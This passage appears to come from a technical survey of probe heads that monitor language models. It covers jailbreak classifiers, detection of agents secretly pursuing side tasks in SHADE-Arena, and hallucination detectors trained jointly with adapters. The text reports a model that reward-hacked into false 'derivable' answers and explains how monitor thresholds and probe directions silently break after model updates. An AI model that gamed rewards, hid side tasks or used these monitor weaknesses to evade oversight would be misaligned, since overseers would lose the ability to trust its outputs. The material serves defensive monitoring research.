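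### More training data for larger heads

Larger heads can also use more training data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 conversations labeled for whether the model states something it believes to be false. They trained several kinds of head on them, including a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across six of the base's layers.

They tested the heads on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent does an official task and, in some runs, secretly works on another. After each action, they appended a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested, and compared the head's scores for "Yes" and "No". On a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, the strongest head reached an AUROC of 0.987. The best language-model monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning reached 0.977 and used orders of magnitude more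 compute. Detection improved as the training set grew, even though almost none of the training text came from the monitored models.

### Long inputs and the Gemini heads

An attention head weights each token by softmax, which causes problems when the input is much longer than the training examples. Suppose one harmful token has an attention score of 5 and all the others have 0. The harmful token gets 60% of the weight in a 100-token input but only 0.15% in a 100,000-token input, where harmless text determines nearly all of the output. The problem is worse with the scoring gate, because tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1. No token can have more than about 7.4 times the weight of another, so a single token's share in a 1,000-token prompt stays below 1%.

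Kramár and colleagues also ran into the opposite error, with attention heads raising too many false alarms on long prompts. Training on long prompts would help, but it cost them more than ten times as much for similar results. They changed the head's design instead. Their MultiMax head passes each token's hidden state through a small neural network to get yⱼ, then takes the highest-scoring token for each of several value vectors vₕ:

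f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Adding harmless text can't lower the maximum token score, but it can raise it, because any extra token might score high by accident. The head they selected takes attention-weighted averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest average, so a stray token has less effect.

The selected head had an error rate comparable to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to do the same job, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The tests were demanding because they included long prompts, known jailbreaks and automated attacks, none of which had been used to train the head or choose its threshold. Kramár and colleagues then combined the head with Flash, using two thresholds. They kept the head's classification when its score was very low or very high, and sent the prompts in between to Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the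 head or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

The heads needed varied training data as well as design changes to generalise broadly. None of these changes did much to stop attackers who adapt their prompts to the monitor.

### A linear head on every layer

Cunningham and colleagues keep the head linear but give it more input. They join the hidden states from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector per token and multiply it by a single weight vector. The head scores an answer while the model is writing it, but each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin with the same innocent sentences, and ordinary cross-entropy would push the head's probability of harm on those sentences toward 0.5.

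Their loss deals with this in two steps. It first averages the raw score over the latest 16 tokens, giving z̄ₜ at position t, and then weights each position by how harmful it looks:

loss = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

A position with an averaged score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one at −3. In a harmful exchange, training therefore concentrates on the passage that already scores high, and the harmless opening has little effect. In a harmless exchange, it concentrates on the worst false alarm, the one that would have cut off a legitimate answer.

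Cunningham and colleagues tested the head on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by human testers, with the threshold set for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly matching a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The head did worse with fewer layers, and also without the averaging or the weighting. It flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Its mistakes differed from theirs, so a combined score from the head and the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone.

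In the production design, a head on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The final raw score is 0.55 times the head's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system for a month on real traffic as a shadow deployment, which scores exchanges without acting on them. The head escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. A false alarm from the head only adds some computation, so its threshold can be far lower than if it refused requests by itself. The system used about one fortieth of the computation of an earlier classifier that ran on every exchange.

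The evidence on robustness is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for an earlier two-stage system without a head. At the earlier system's rate, they would have expected to find 1.7, so finding only one could easily be luck.

### When the base changes under the head

Each of these heads uses the hidden states of the base model it was trained on. Developers regularly update their models, and an update unrelated to the head can still change those hidden states.

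Duan measured how often updating a model breaks a linear head trained on its hidden states. He trained heads for four properties on two small chat models, updated the models in twelve ways and ran the old heads on the new hidden states. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43% of cases, and QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a quantized base, in 54%. Merging the adapter into the weights made no difference.

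The damage also depended on the property. The table covers all twelve kinds of update, and its last column gives the number of AUROC drops of 0.05 or more.

| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situation | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
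| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Unsafe or merely unsafe-looking prompt | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

The head for high-stakes situations lost almost 12 points of recall at a false-positive rate a monitor might use, even though AUROC fell by only 0.014. That head used synthetic examples, so its exact figures may not carry over to real conversations.

The information usually survived the update. Heads retrained on the new hidden states recovered most of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mainly moved the signal away from the old head's direction. Duan often didn't need new labels to repair the head. In a smaller follow-up test, Duan realigned the new hidden states with the old ones without any labels, which repaired all 111 cases that needed repair.

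The position a head reads from may matter as well. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests heads that detect information about a text's authorship, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Heads that read the text itself performed almost as well when moved between the two versions of the model. But post-training rearranged the information at the position where the model forms its answer, and in four of six model families even newly trained heads did worse there on at least one set of texts. Duan's prompt heads read the last token of the prompt, close to where an answer begins, which might explain part of their decline. But his heads that read the response deteriorated at least as much, so choosing another position isn't a dependable fix.

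### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, provide a clear case of an old head that still ranks examples correctly but gives the wrong verdicts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on logic puzzles that ask whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. The model got a fixed reward for answering "derivable" without a valid proof. It got a reward for "underivable" only if it also gave a complete list of derivable facts that a checker accepted. When the reward for the unproved answer was too high, the model learned to answer "derivable" almost every time, even when that was false.

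Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear head to distinguish derivable goals from underivable ones, with a score above 0 meaning derivable. The head played no part in the reward. They later applied it, unchanged, to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Its AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, but at the original cutoff it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable goals as derivable, so an overseer using that cutoff would have missed more than half of each model's false "derivable" answers. The mean score for underivable goals had risen from below 0 to above it, though it was still below the mean for derivable goals. In models that ended training honest, the same head and cutoff were right 91% to 99.6% of the time.

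The two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three underivable goals score −3, −2 and −1 and three derivable ones score 1, 2 and 3. A cutoff of 0 classifies all six correctly. If training moves the first group to 1, 2 and 3 and the second to 4, 5 and 6, AUROC is still 1.0, but the old cutoff classifies all six as derivable. A cutoff of 3.5 would classify them correctly again.

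A much smaller shift can ruin a monitor with a strict threshold. If an update adds the same vector δ to every hidden state, every raw score moves by w·δ and AUROC stays the same. Suppose the harmless scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags 0.1% of them. A shift of one standard deviation toward the threshold raises that rate to 1.8%, or 18 times as many false alarms. A shift the other way reduces false alarms but makes the head miss more harmful cases. The developer therefore has to check the false-positive rate and recall at the threshold in use, as well as the AUROC.

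The experiment used one small model, synthetic puzzles and a head that reads a single token position, so the ranking may be less reliable in other settings. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 study by Nabi in which the same kind of reinforcement learning rotated the head's direction, although a refitted head kept its accuracy.

### Moving a head to another model

Reusing a head is harder when the base is replaced than when it is updated. Two models can have hidden states of the same length in which the individual numbers represent different things. *Relative Representations* reports that ordinary linear heads moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, did no better than chance.

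Its alternative describes each text by how it compares with a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. For a text x and an anchor a, both models compute

s(x, a) = arccos( g(x)·g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ · ‖g(a)‖) )

where g joins the hidden states from all layers into one vector. The head receives one angle per anchor, 300 or 600 in total, whatever the size of the model. Rotating all the vectors or multiplying them by the same positive constant leaves every angle unchanged, so a head trained on the angles can work where a head on the raw numbers fails. Adding the same vector to every state does change the angles, so anchors don't protect against every shift. Setting up a new model requires one pass over the anchor texts and no labels.

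The paper compares two kinds of heads for detecting unsafe answers, those trained on the model they monitor and anchored heads brought over from other models. The figures are AUROCs averaged over six models.

| Dataset | Ordinary head, same model | Anchored head, same model | Anchored head from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |

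The paper reports that this kept an average of 85% of the AUROC above chance, with about 81% on BeaverTails and 90% on Toxic-chat. Recall at a 10% false-positive rate fell further. Transfer to model families outside the original six was less reliable. On BeaverTails, AUROC fell to 0.63 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.58 on GPT-OSS-20B, though unsafe answers were so rare in these two tests that the estimates are noisy.

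Transfer failed more clearly on the maths task. A head transferred to GPT-OSS-20B was close to chance at predicting which solutions were correct, with an AUROC of 0.52, while heads trained on that model reached about 0.79. The information was in the model, but the transferred head couldn't use it. Anchored heads degraded less than ordinary ones after LoRA and QLoRA updates to the same model, which may be their more practical use. For a new model, they are a reasonable starting point until the developer has labels.

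### When refitting is enough

After an update, if the AUROC has not changed but the false-positive rate has, the developer only needs to set a new threshold. This requires only harmless examples, which are much easier to collect than attacks. If the AUROC has fallen, the developer can refit the head or try realigning the hidden states. Refitting takes little work for a head that judges prompts, since the old labels still apply and the new base only has to process the same text again. A head that judges the model's own answers may need new labels, because the updated model writes different answers and may make different mistakes.

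Refitting is not enough if a new head trained on the updated base's hidden states also performs poorly. The update may have weakened the signal, as in some of the models in *Represented but misread*, or the signal may never have been easy to extract, as with the linear head for invented entities on its original base. A larger head, reading from a different layer, or more varied training data may still help. If they don't, the remaining options are to give the head its own trainable layers or to let its loss change the base.

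## Train the head and a shared adapter together

Obeso and colleagues fitted a linear head to a frozen Llama-3.3-70B, but it missed about a third of the invented entities in long answers. To catch more, they trained the head together with a shared LoRA adapter, which stays on while the model writes. They measured the gain in detection and the change in the text on the same model, so readers can work out how much the text changes for a given gain.

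### Labelling every token

Training required long answers with every invented detail marked. Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts, and wrote a set ten times larger, LongFact++. It contains questions about specialised topics and landmark court cases, and requests for biographies and citations. Each prompt ended with a request for as many names, dates and numbers as possible, which gave the model many chances to invent details.

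Claude Sonnet 4 with web search then picked out the entities in each answer, looked for evidence, and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The last two count as invented, so a genuine but obscure citation that the search can't find becomes a positive example. Claude occasionally annotated text that wasn't in the answer, so the pipeline discards any span it can't match word for word.

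Obeso and colleagues audited the labels in two ways. A person independently checked 50 entities and agreed with 84% of the labels, though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. They also planted 904 errors in 100 reworded Wikipedia passages. The pipeline caught 729 of them, or 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities it checked. It correctly labeled every planted error it picked out, so it missed the others only because it didn't pick them out.

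If 200 of 1,000 entities were invented, a pipeline with the audited error rates would flag 161 of them and 126 of the 800 genuine ones, so 44% of the positive labels would be wrong. The test labels have the same noise, so even a perfect head would get an AUROC below 1. When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 test answers, the measured AUROC rose by about 0.01 with no change to the heads.

The labels are also the main expense. Annotating the 22,000 long answers in the main training set costs roughly $15,000, or about $0.70 per answer. Training the adapter and head on the 8-billion-parameter Llama takes less than two hours on one H100 GPU.

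### Token and span losses

A label covers a whole span of text, but the mistake may be in a single token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, and ordinary cross-entropy would train the head to give "born" a high score as well. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

L_detect = (1 − ω) · Σᵢ cᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σₛ BCE(yₛ, maxᵢ pᵢ)

The first sum runs over every token i. The second runs over the labelled spans s and takes the highest token score in each span. Tokens outside all spans count as negative. The weight cᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a span and 1 for all others.

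Suppose an invented span has three tokens that score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token loss is 2.30 + 2.30 + 0.11 = 4.71, mostly because the two harmless tokens scored low. The span loss is only 0.11, because one high score is enough. If the span were genuine, the same scores would give a span loss of 2.30, because every token in a genuine span has to score low.

Training raises ω gradually from 0 to 1. The maximum passes a gradient only through the highest-scoring token, and an untrained head can't reliably pick the right one. The token loss gives every token a gradient at first, and the span loss then lets the head learn to give the highest score to the token that reveals the error. The low weight outside spans also limits the harm from errors the annotator missed. For example, an invented name that Claude overlooked counts as a negative example, but with only a tenth of the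 weight.

### The adapters and the total loss

The head reads layer 30 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and every layer before it has adapters. The total loss is

L = (1 − λ) · L_detect + λ · L_reg

where L_reg is either the language-modelling loss or the KL divergence KL(q ‖ q₀). Most of the paper's experiments use the language-modelling loss with λ = 0.01, which gives detection 99 times the weight. At λ = 0.5 the two weights are equal, but the two losses are on different scales, so their influence on the base need not be.

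### What the adapter did to the text

Obeso and colleagues measured output drift in three ways. They averaged the KL divergence per token over the original model's answers to 750 demanding user prompts from Arena-Hard-Auto. They had GPT-4.1 compare the trained and original models' answers to the same prompts, where a 50% win rate means the two models did equally well. They also tested both models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The AUROCs are for detecting invented entities in LongFact answers, and all results are for Llama-3.1-8B.

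| Training | AUROC | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head, frozen base | 0.8535 | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Adapter, no restraint | 0.8938 | 0.1048 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| Adapter, language-modelling loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.8938 | 0.0502 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| Adapter, language-modelling loss, λ = 0.5 | 0.8880 | 0.0610 | 47.2% | 72.1% |
| Adapter, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.8939 | 0.0506 | 32.5% | 67.6% |
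| Adapter, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.8898 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

Without restraint, the adapter raised AUROC by 0.040, but the model lost 7.5 points on MMLU and nearly two thirds of its comparisons with the original. The KL penalty at λ = 0.5 kept most of the benefit and removed nearly all of the damage:

detection gain kept = (0.8898 − 0.8535) / (0.8938 − 0.8535) = 90%

drift removed = 1 − 0.0046 / 0.1048 = 96%

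This is a very good tradeoff, and it suggests that most of the drift without a penalty contributed little to detection. The detection loss itself did not penalize drift in the base.

The win rate of 52.8% doesn't show that the adapter improved the model's writing. Its 90% interval runs from 50.8% to 54.9%, just above 50%. But with the KL penalty at λ = 0.9999, which should keep the model's writing almost unchanged, the win rate was 46.3%, with an interval from 44.3% to 48.8%. The intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs, so I would treat both results as parity.

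A KL divergence of 0.0046 per token is small, but it adds up to 2.3 over a 500-token answer. If the drift is similar on text that the trained model writes, a 500-token answer from that model would typically be about ten times as likely under it as under the original. The two models' answers to the same prompt can therefore differ visibly even though neither is better.

The λ = 0.01 rows show that KL divergence doesn't determine quality either. A weak KL penalty halved the drift, but GPT-4.1 judged the answers no better than the unrestrained model's. The model trained with the language-modelling loss at λ = 0.5 drifted further, yet won 47.2% of its comparisons. This may be because a judge responds to which words changed, whereas KL divergence depends on how far the probabilities moved. Obeso and colleagues report the full trade-off only for the 8-billion-parameter model, and none of their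 three measures covers refusals of harmful requests.

### Why the KL penalty was more predictable

With the KL penalty, raising λ steadily reduced the drift but slightly worsened detection. With the language-modelling loss, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the drift from 0.0502 to 0.0610, which Obeso and colleagues attribute to overfitting. This loss rewards the base for predicting the training answers, and the base can keep getting better at that after it has moved away from the original model.

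Suppose the original model gives token A a probability of 0.7 and token B 0.3, and the training answer continues with A. If training raises A's probability to 0.9, the language-modelling loss falls from 0.36 to 0.11, while the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.12. The KL penalty is lowest at the original probabilities, whichever token comes next.

With enough of the original model's own text, the language-modelling loss would also be lowest at the original probabilities, because A would follow 70% of the time and B 30%. The training text probably didn't match those probabilities. Obeso and colleagues generated the long answers at a temperature of 0.1, which raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling, so the model would pick A 99.98% of the time. They also pooled answers from five models, and only about 10,000 of the 25,000 came from the 8-billion-parameter Llama. If the language-modelling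 loss ran over the same answers as the detection loss, it trained the base to assign more extreme probabilities than the original, to write more like the four other models, and to reproduce the invented citations in those answers.

Capability tests such as MMLU can easily miss changes in the base's probabilities. The base trained with the language-modelling loss at λ = 0.5 scored 72.1% on MMLU, slightly above the original, although its probabilities had moved 13 times as far as those of the base trained with the equivalent KL penalty.

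### Results on other kinds of text

Kumar and colleagues' theory, from work on image classifiers, suggests that joint training could do worse than a frozen base on unfamiliar inputs. Obeso and colleagues tested their heads on medical questions from HealthBench, short trivia questions from TriviaQA, and competition problems from MATH. The training mix included trivia questions but not the medical or maths sets. Each cell gives AUROC, followed by recall at a 10% false-positive rate.

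| Test set | 8B, linear head | 8B, with adapter | 70B, linear head | 70B, with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.854, 58.8% | 0.894, 68.0% | 0.867, 64.5% | 0.905, 72.3% |
| HealthBench | 0.856, 58.4% | 0.896, 68.0% | 0.873, 64.8% | 0.906, 71.2% |
| TriviaQA | 0.918, 76.5% | 0.965, 90.6% | 0.948, 85.9% | 0.983, 94.9% |
| MATH | 0.845, 57.4% | 0.885, 69.1% | 0.864, 68.8% | 0.875, 64.8% |

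The adapter kept its advantage on the medical questions, though these are a mild test because the training prompts also covered medicine. MATH differs much more from the training prompts. It has no names or citations to invent, so each solution is scored by its highest-scoring token and labeled by whether its final answer is right. The adapter still raised AUROC by 0.04 on the 8-billion-parameter model.

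On the 70-billion-parameter model, AUROC rose by 0.011 but recall fell by 4 points. Since AUROC covers every threshold, the adapter must have improved the ranking at looser thresholds and worsened it near the threshold a monitor might use. But the test has only 500 problems. If the model got a fifth of them wrong, a 4-point drop would be four solutions, so this is weak evidence that joint training hurts on distant inputs.

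These figures probably don't describe the adapter with the strong KL penalty, because the paper's default is the language-modelling loss at λ = 0.01. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the default version won only 34.4% of its comparisons with the original. The trade-off results give only the LongFact AUROC for the version with near-zero drift. A developer who wants both unchanged text and detection on unfamiliar inputs would have to test that combination.

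Extra trainable weights alone don't explain the adapter's gain. Obeso and colleagues also asked each model directly whether a sentence in its own answer contained a hallucination. On long answers, this gave AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.68, and training LoRA adapters to answer that question correctly helped only marginally. Uncertainty scores based on next-token probabilities never exceeded 0.76 on long answers, although on trivia they beat the 8-billion-parameter model's linear head, 0.938 to 0.918.

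*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) tested a version of the head with a weak KL penalty, λ = 0.05, on a different kind of hallucination. When a model answers questions from supplied documents, any statement the documents don't support counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The head's token-level AUROC was about 0.70 on two of the paper's three test sets and 0.76 on the third. Its AUROC was 0.95 when it scored whole answers in HaluEval, a set of synthetic errors. The head's training labels came from checking facts against the web, so training did little to teach it whether a document supports a statement.

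### Reading answers from other models

Obeso and colleagues trained an adapter and head for each of five models on that model's own answers, then tested each on the other models' answers. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own answers. Training on another model's answers also worked, and a head on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B as on Mistral's own.

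So the head can judge from the text whether a name or date fits what the reading model has learned, and it mostly isn't detecting an internal signal from the model that wrote the answer. This would explain why larger models made better detectors, and why every detector did better on answers from smaller models. A detector built on a small model can't check an obscure fact that only a larger model has learned. The larger models also had larger adapters, which may account for some of their advantage.

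A developer could therefore use one model to generate answers and another to monitor them, but would have to run both. The training answers must also resemble the answers to be monitored. When Obeso and colleagues tested linear heads, those trained only on trivia had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than those trained on long answers, no matter how many trivia examples were used. Training on long answers lowered AUROC on trivia by less than 0.05.

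### Stopping an answer

Obeso and colleagues ran one practical test of the strongly penalised version. They gave the models SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and stopped an answer as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the 70-billion-parameter model attempted 19.1% of the questions instead of 76.1%, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%.

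The monitor reduced wrong answers from 54.9% to 9.5% of all questions, but it also reduced right answers from 21.2% to 9.6%. Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical for users who expect a helpful answer.

### Changes in how the model expresses uncertainty

Some of the adapters made the model more cautious. In one example, the original Llama-3.3-70B confidently named the wrong referee for a match, while the adapted model also gave a wrong name but added that it couldn't confirm it. In another, an adapted Llama-3.1-8B cited studies on collagen for arthritis, then wrote in its reference list that it couldn't find them. Obeso and colleagues call these observations anecdotal and give no rate. They saw the effect only when the head read the last layer and the restraint was weak.

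The loss doesn't reward caution. The detection loss is computed on a fixed set of answers, so the base can't lower it by inventing less. The change must be a side effect, and the last layer is a likely place for one because the output matrix and the head both use its hidden state. Moving that state along the head's weight vector may happen to make phrases such as "cannot confirm" more likely. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't fully explain why a head only two layers lower on the 8-billion-parameter model had no visible effect.

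Ridder and colleagues measured a larger change with a head in the middle of the model. They trained LoRA adapters and a small neural-network head together, giving the language-modelling loss and the detection loss equal weight, with no KL penalty. The supplied documents contained answers to only half of the questions, so an ideal model would refuse 50% of the time. The questions were about facts more recent than the models' training data, so the models couldn't answer from memory. As a control, they trained adapters without a head on correct reference answers. The results are for Llama-2-7B.

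| Measure | Original | Adapter and head | Adapter, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a hallucination | 57.0% | 13.3% | 43.8% |
| Same, answerable questions | 43.0% | 15.5% | 60.9% |
| Same, unanswerable questions | 70.9% | 11.1% | 26.8% |
| Questions refused | 23.0% | 45.2% | 66.6% |

The text-only model refused more often but still invented answers when the documents contained the right one. Joint training reduced hallucinations on both kinds of question and raised AUROC from 0.789 to 0.896. The head's gradient may not account for the whole improvement, because the reference answers contain no hallucinations for a head to learn from, so the two runs probably trained on different text as well as different losses. The benefit was much smaller on a better model, Qwen3-4B, where the hallucination rate fell from 5.6% to 3.6%.

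Ridder and colleagues also measured how much detection performance they gave up by keeping the model able to generate text. Training Qwen3-4B for detection alone raised token-level AUROC from 0.927 to 0.931, and moving the head to the last layer raised it to 0.937. They found little loss of fluency or relevance in the jointly trained models' answers, but they didn't test other capabilities.

### A nonlinear head with a KL term

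A more flexible head might find the signal without changing the base. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear head with a small neural network on Qwen2.5-7B. Their loss has four parts, which put extra weight on difficult tokens, score whole spans, penalise high scores on too many tokens, and apply a KL penalty.

On LongFact answers, the nonlinear head had a higher AUROC than the linear head, 0.953 against 0.902, but recall at a 10% false-positive rate rose only from 68.9% to 70.2%. On trivia, recall rose from 17.3% to 68.9%. On HealthBench, the linear head had the higher AUROC, 0.965 against 0.955, but the nonlinear head had slightly better recall.

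It isn't clear what these results compare. Liang and Wang describe the base as frozen, yet they justify the KL penalty as a way to keep a model with LoRA adapters close to the original. With a frozen base the divergence is always zero, so removing the penalty couldn't affect the results, but they report that it lowered AUROC by 0.023. They also report different language-modelling losses for the two kinds of head, whereas a frozen base would give the same loss with either. Either adapters were active in at least some runs, or the differences come from something else in the set-up. AUROC and accuracy are also identical to four decimal places in every comparison of the heads. They measure different things, so one of the two columns is probably an error.

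The paper therefore doesn't establish whether a nonlinear head can replace the adapter, or how much using both would reduce text quality. A nonlinear head with an adapter could also behave differently from a linear head with one. For a head with raw score f(h), the gradient at the hidden state is (p − y) · ∇f(h). The factor ∇f(h) is always w for a linear head but depends on h for a neural network, so training a neural network head can push different examples in different directions, which makes the resulting change to the base harder to describe or undo.

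### What the KL penalty leaves free

A KL penalty depends only on the output probabilities, so it limits changes to the hidden states only where they change those probabilities. Joint training relies on the hidden-state changes that leave the probabilities the same.

If two models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, their last hidden states are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, provided that the states and the output rows vary in every direction. A developer could then recover any linear head by refitting it. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the probabilities are only close. An earlier paper, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation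 relates their hidden states.

A KL penalty barely limits changes in the hidden state that affect only the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, and a change in the hidden state raises A's lead over B in raw output score from 14 to 20. B's probability falls from about one in a million to two in a billion, and the KL divergence is less than 0.000001. If the safety head reads the same direction, its raw score also changes by 6, enough to take its output from 0.05 to 0.95. If A's lead had instead gone from 0 to 6, the hidden state would have moved equally far, but the KL divergence would have been 0.68, nearly a million times larger.

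Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence does limit the movement if no token's probability falls below some minimum τ:

D² ≤ (4 · (ln τ)² / τ) · KL

D is the distance between the two models' raw output scores, with each set centred on zero and the squared distance averaged over inputs. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/128,000. At that value and a KL divergence of 0.0046, the formula allows D to be as large as 570, which is too loose a limit to be useful in practice.

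They also showed the effect in trained networks. They trained a teacher to recognise 33 kinds of bird and 33 visual attributes, such as crest colour, then used KL divergence to train students to copy its output probabilities for the bird classes. These students named the birds accurately, but a linear head could recover the attributes from their hidden states only slightly more often than chance. Other students, trained to match the teacher's raw scores using the absolute difference as the loss, came within 17 points of the teacher's accuracy on attributes.

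An adapter on a language model is unlikely to lose this much, because it starts from the original model's weights, while the students had to learn their hidden states from the teacher's outputs. But the theory covers only the last hidden state before the output, and earlier layers can have more freedom to change. If there are adapters both above and below the head, as in Ridder and colleagues' design, the upper ones can cancel a change made by the lower ones before it affects the text.

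Matching raw scores instead of probabilities would close part of the gap. In the two-token example, it penalizes moving the lead from 14 to 20 as much as moving it from 0 to 6. But it might also block some of the movement that makes inventions easier to detect. Nielsen and colleagues tested it for copying a teacher, not for training a safety head.

The gap matters most to a developer who runs several heads on one base. Duan found that ordinary LoRA updates often broke linear heads trained before the update, and a shared adapter is the same kind of update. An adapter trained to expose invented citations could barely change the model's text and still shift the scores of a cyber-misuse head. The developer would need to recheck that head's threshold, and perhaps refit the head, before switching the adapter on.

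## Joint training for confidence heads, reward heads and warning tokens

Developers also train base models together with heads for other purposes, such as predicting whether an answer is correct or which of two answers people would prefer. Two other methods use no separate head. One adds a warning token to the model's vocabulary, and the other trains the model to write reasoning that is easier to monitor.

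### Confidence heads

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a head to predict from a question alone whether the model would answer it correctly. They fine-tuned the whole model along with the head, at sizes from 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

The labels came from 30 sampled answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labeled 1 and 10 labeled 0. Averaged over the 30 copies, the gradient at the hidden state is (p − 2/3) · w, where p is the head's predicted probability and w is its weight vector. This gradient is zero when p is 2/3. If all the copies have the same label, as with questions about invented entities, the gradient approaches zero but never reaches it.

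The table gives AUROCs for the 52-billion-parameter model. The version in the last column was trained on the tasks in the first four rows, so the maths problems were new to both versions.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
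| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Even where the trivia-only head ranked unfamiliar questions well, its probabilities were poor. On arithmetic, the mean squared error of its probabilities was 0.194, not much better than the 0.25 from always guessing 0.5. Adding the other tasks to the training set reduced the error to 0.042.

The head responded to new information in the prompt. It estimated an 18% chance that the model knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and a 78% chance when a Wikipedia article with the answer came before the question. The head had been trained on questions without articles.

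A head like this could be learning which questions are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data and trained each on both models' labels separately. With the first model's labels, AUROC was 0.863 from either starting model. With the second model's labels, it was 0.872 starting from the second model and 0.846 starting from the first. So knowledge of the particular model helped a little in only one of the two cases.

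These comparisons vary the training data and the starting model, but the base always trains with the head. They can't show how much of the performance came from changing the base. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tested that directly. Their estimators judge a question together with a proposed answer, and they trained them on about 20,000 graded examples from 16 benchmarks. They compared three designs:

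- a small neural network that reads the last layer of a frozen base;
- the same network with LoRA adapters in the base;
- LoRA adapters with no separate head, trained to make the base choose between two tokens that stand for "no" and "yes".

Kapoor and colleagues found that a head trained on a frozen base beat methods that needed no training, such as using the model's probability for its chosen option, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When they removed the options, so that the model had to write its own answer, the head performed well only if the base was trained too.

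The form of the answer plausibly explains the difference. A multiple-choice answer is a single token, so its probability already partly reflects the model's confidence. A written answer can be phrased in many ways, and the model may give a correct answer a low probability because the phrasing is unusual. The frozen hidden states may not separate unusual phrasing from errors in a form that a small head can use.

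The adapters worked better when training included a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. The results are averages over six base models. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency.

| Adapter training | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Without KL penalty | 29.9% | 0.702 |
| With KL penalty | 10.8% | 0.716 |

In Obeso and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty kept the generated text from degrading but made detection slightly worse. Here it improved the readout, mostly by making the probabilities more accurate. A likely explanation is that the penalty reduced overfitting, since an adapter that has memorised its training examples tends to give overconfident scores on new ones.

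This design doesn't need to change the model's text, because the estimator scores a finished answer and the adapter can be turned off while the model writes.

Both papers used models that are now several generations old, but Obeso and colleagues later compared adapters with linear heads on frozen bases, and their results support the same conclusion. On long answers, they gained little from a method much like Kapoor and colleagues' third design. Heads on frozen bases still have some use. In *Relative Representations*, for example, they predicted correct maths solutions.

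Later work has also weakened the idea that a confidence head reads a model's knowledge of itself. Kapoor and colleagues found that capable models could learn to judge other models' answers without access to those models' internals, and Obeso and colleagues found that the same was true of detecting invented entities.

### Reward heads

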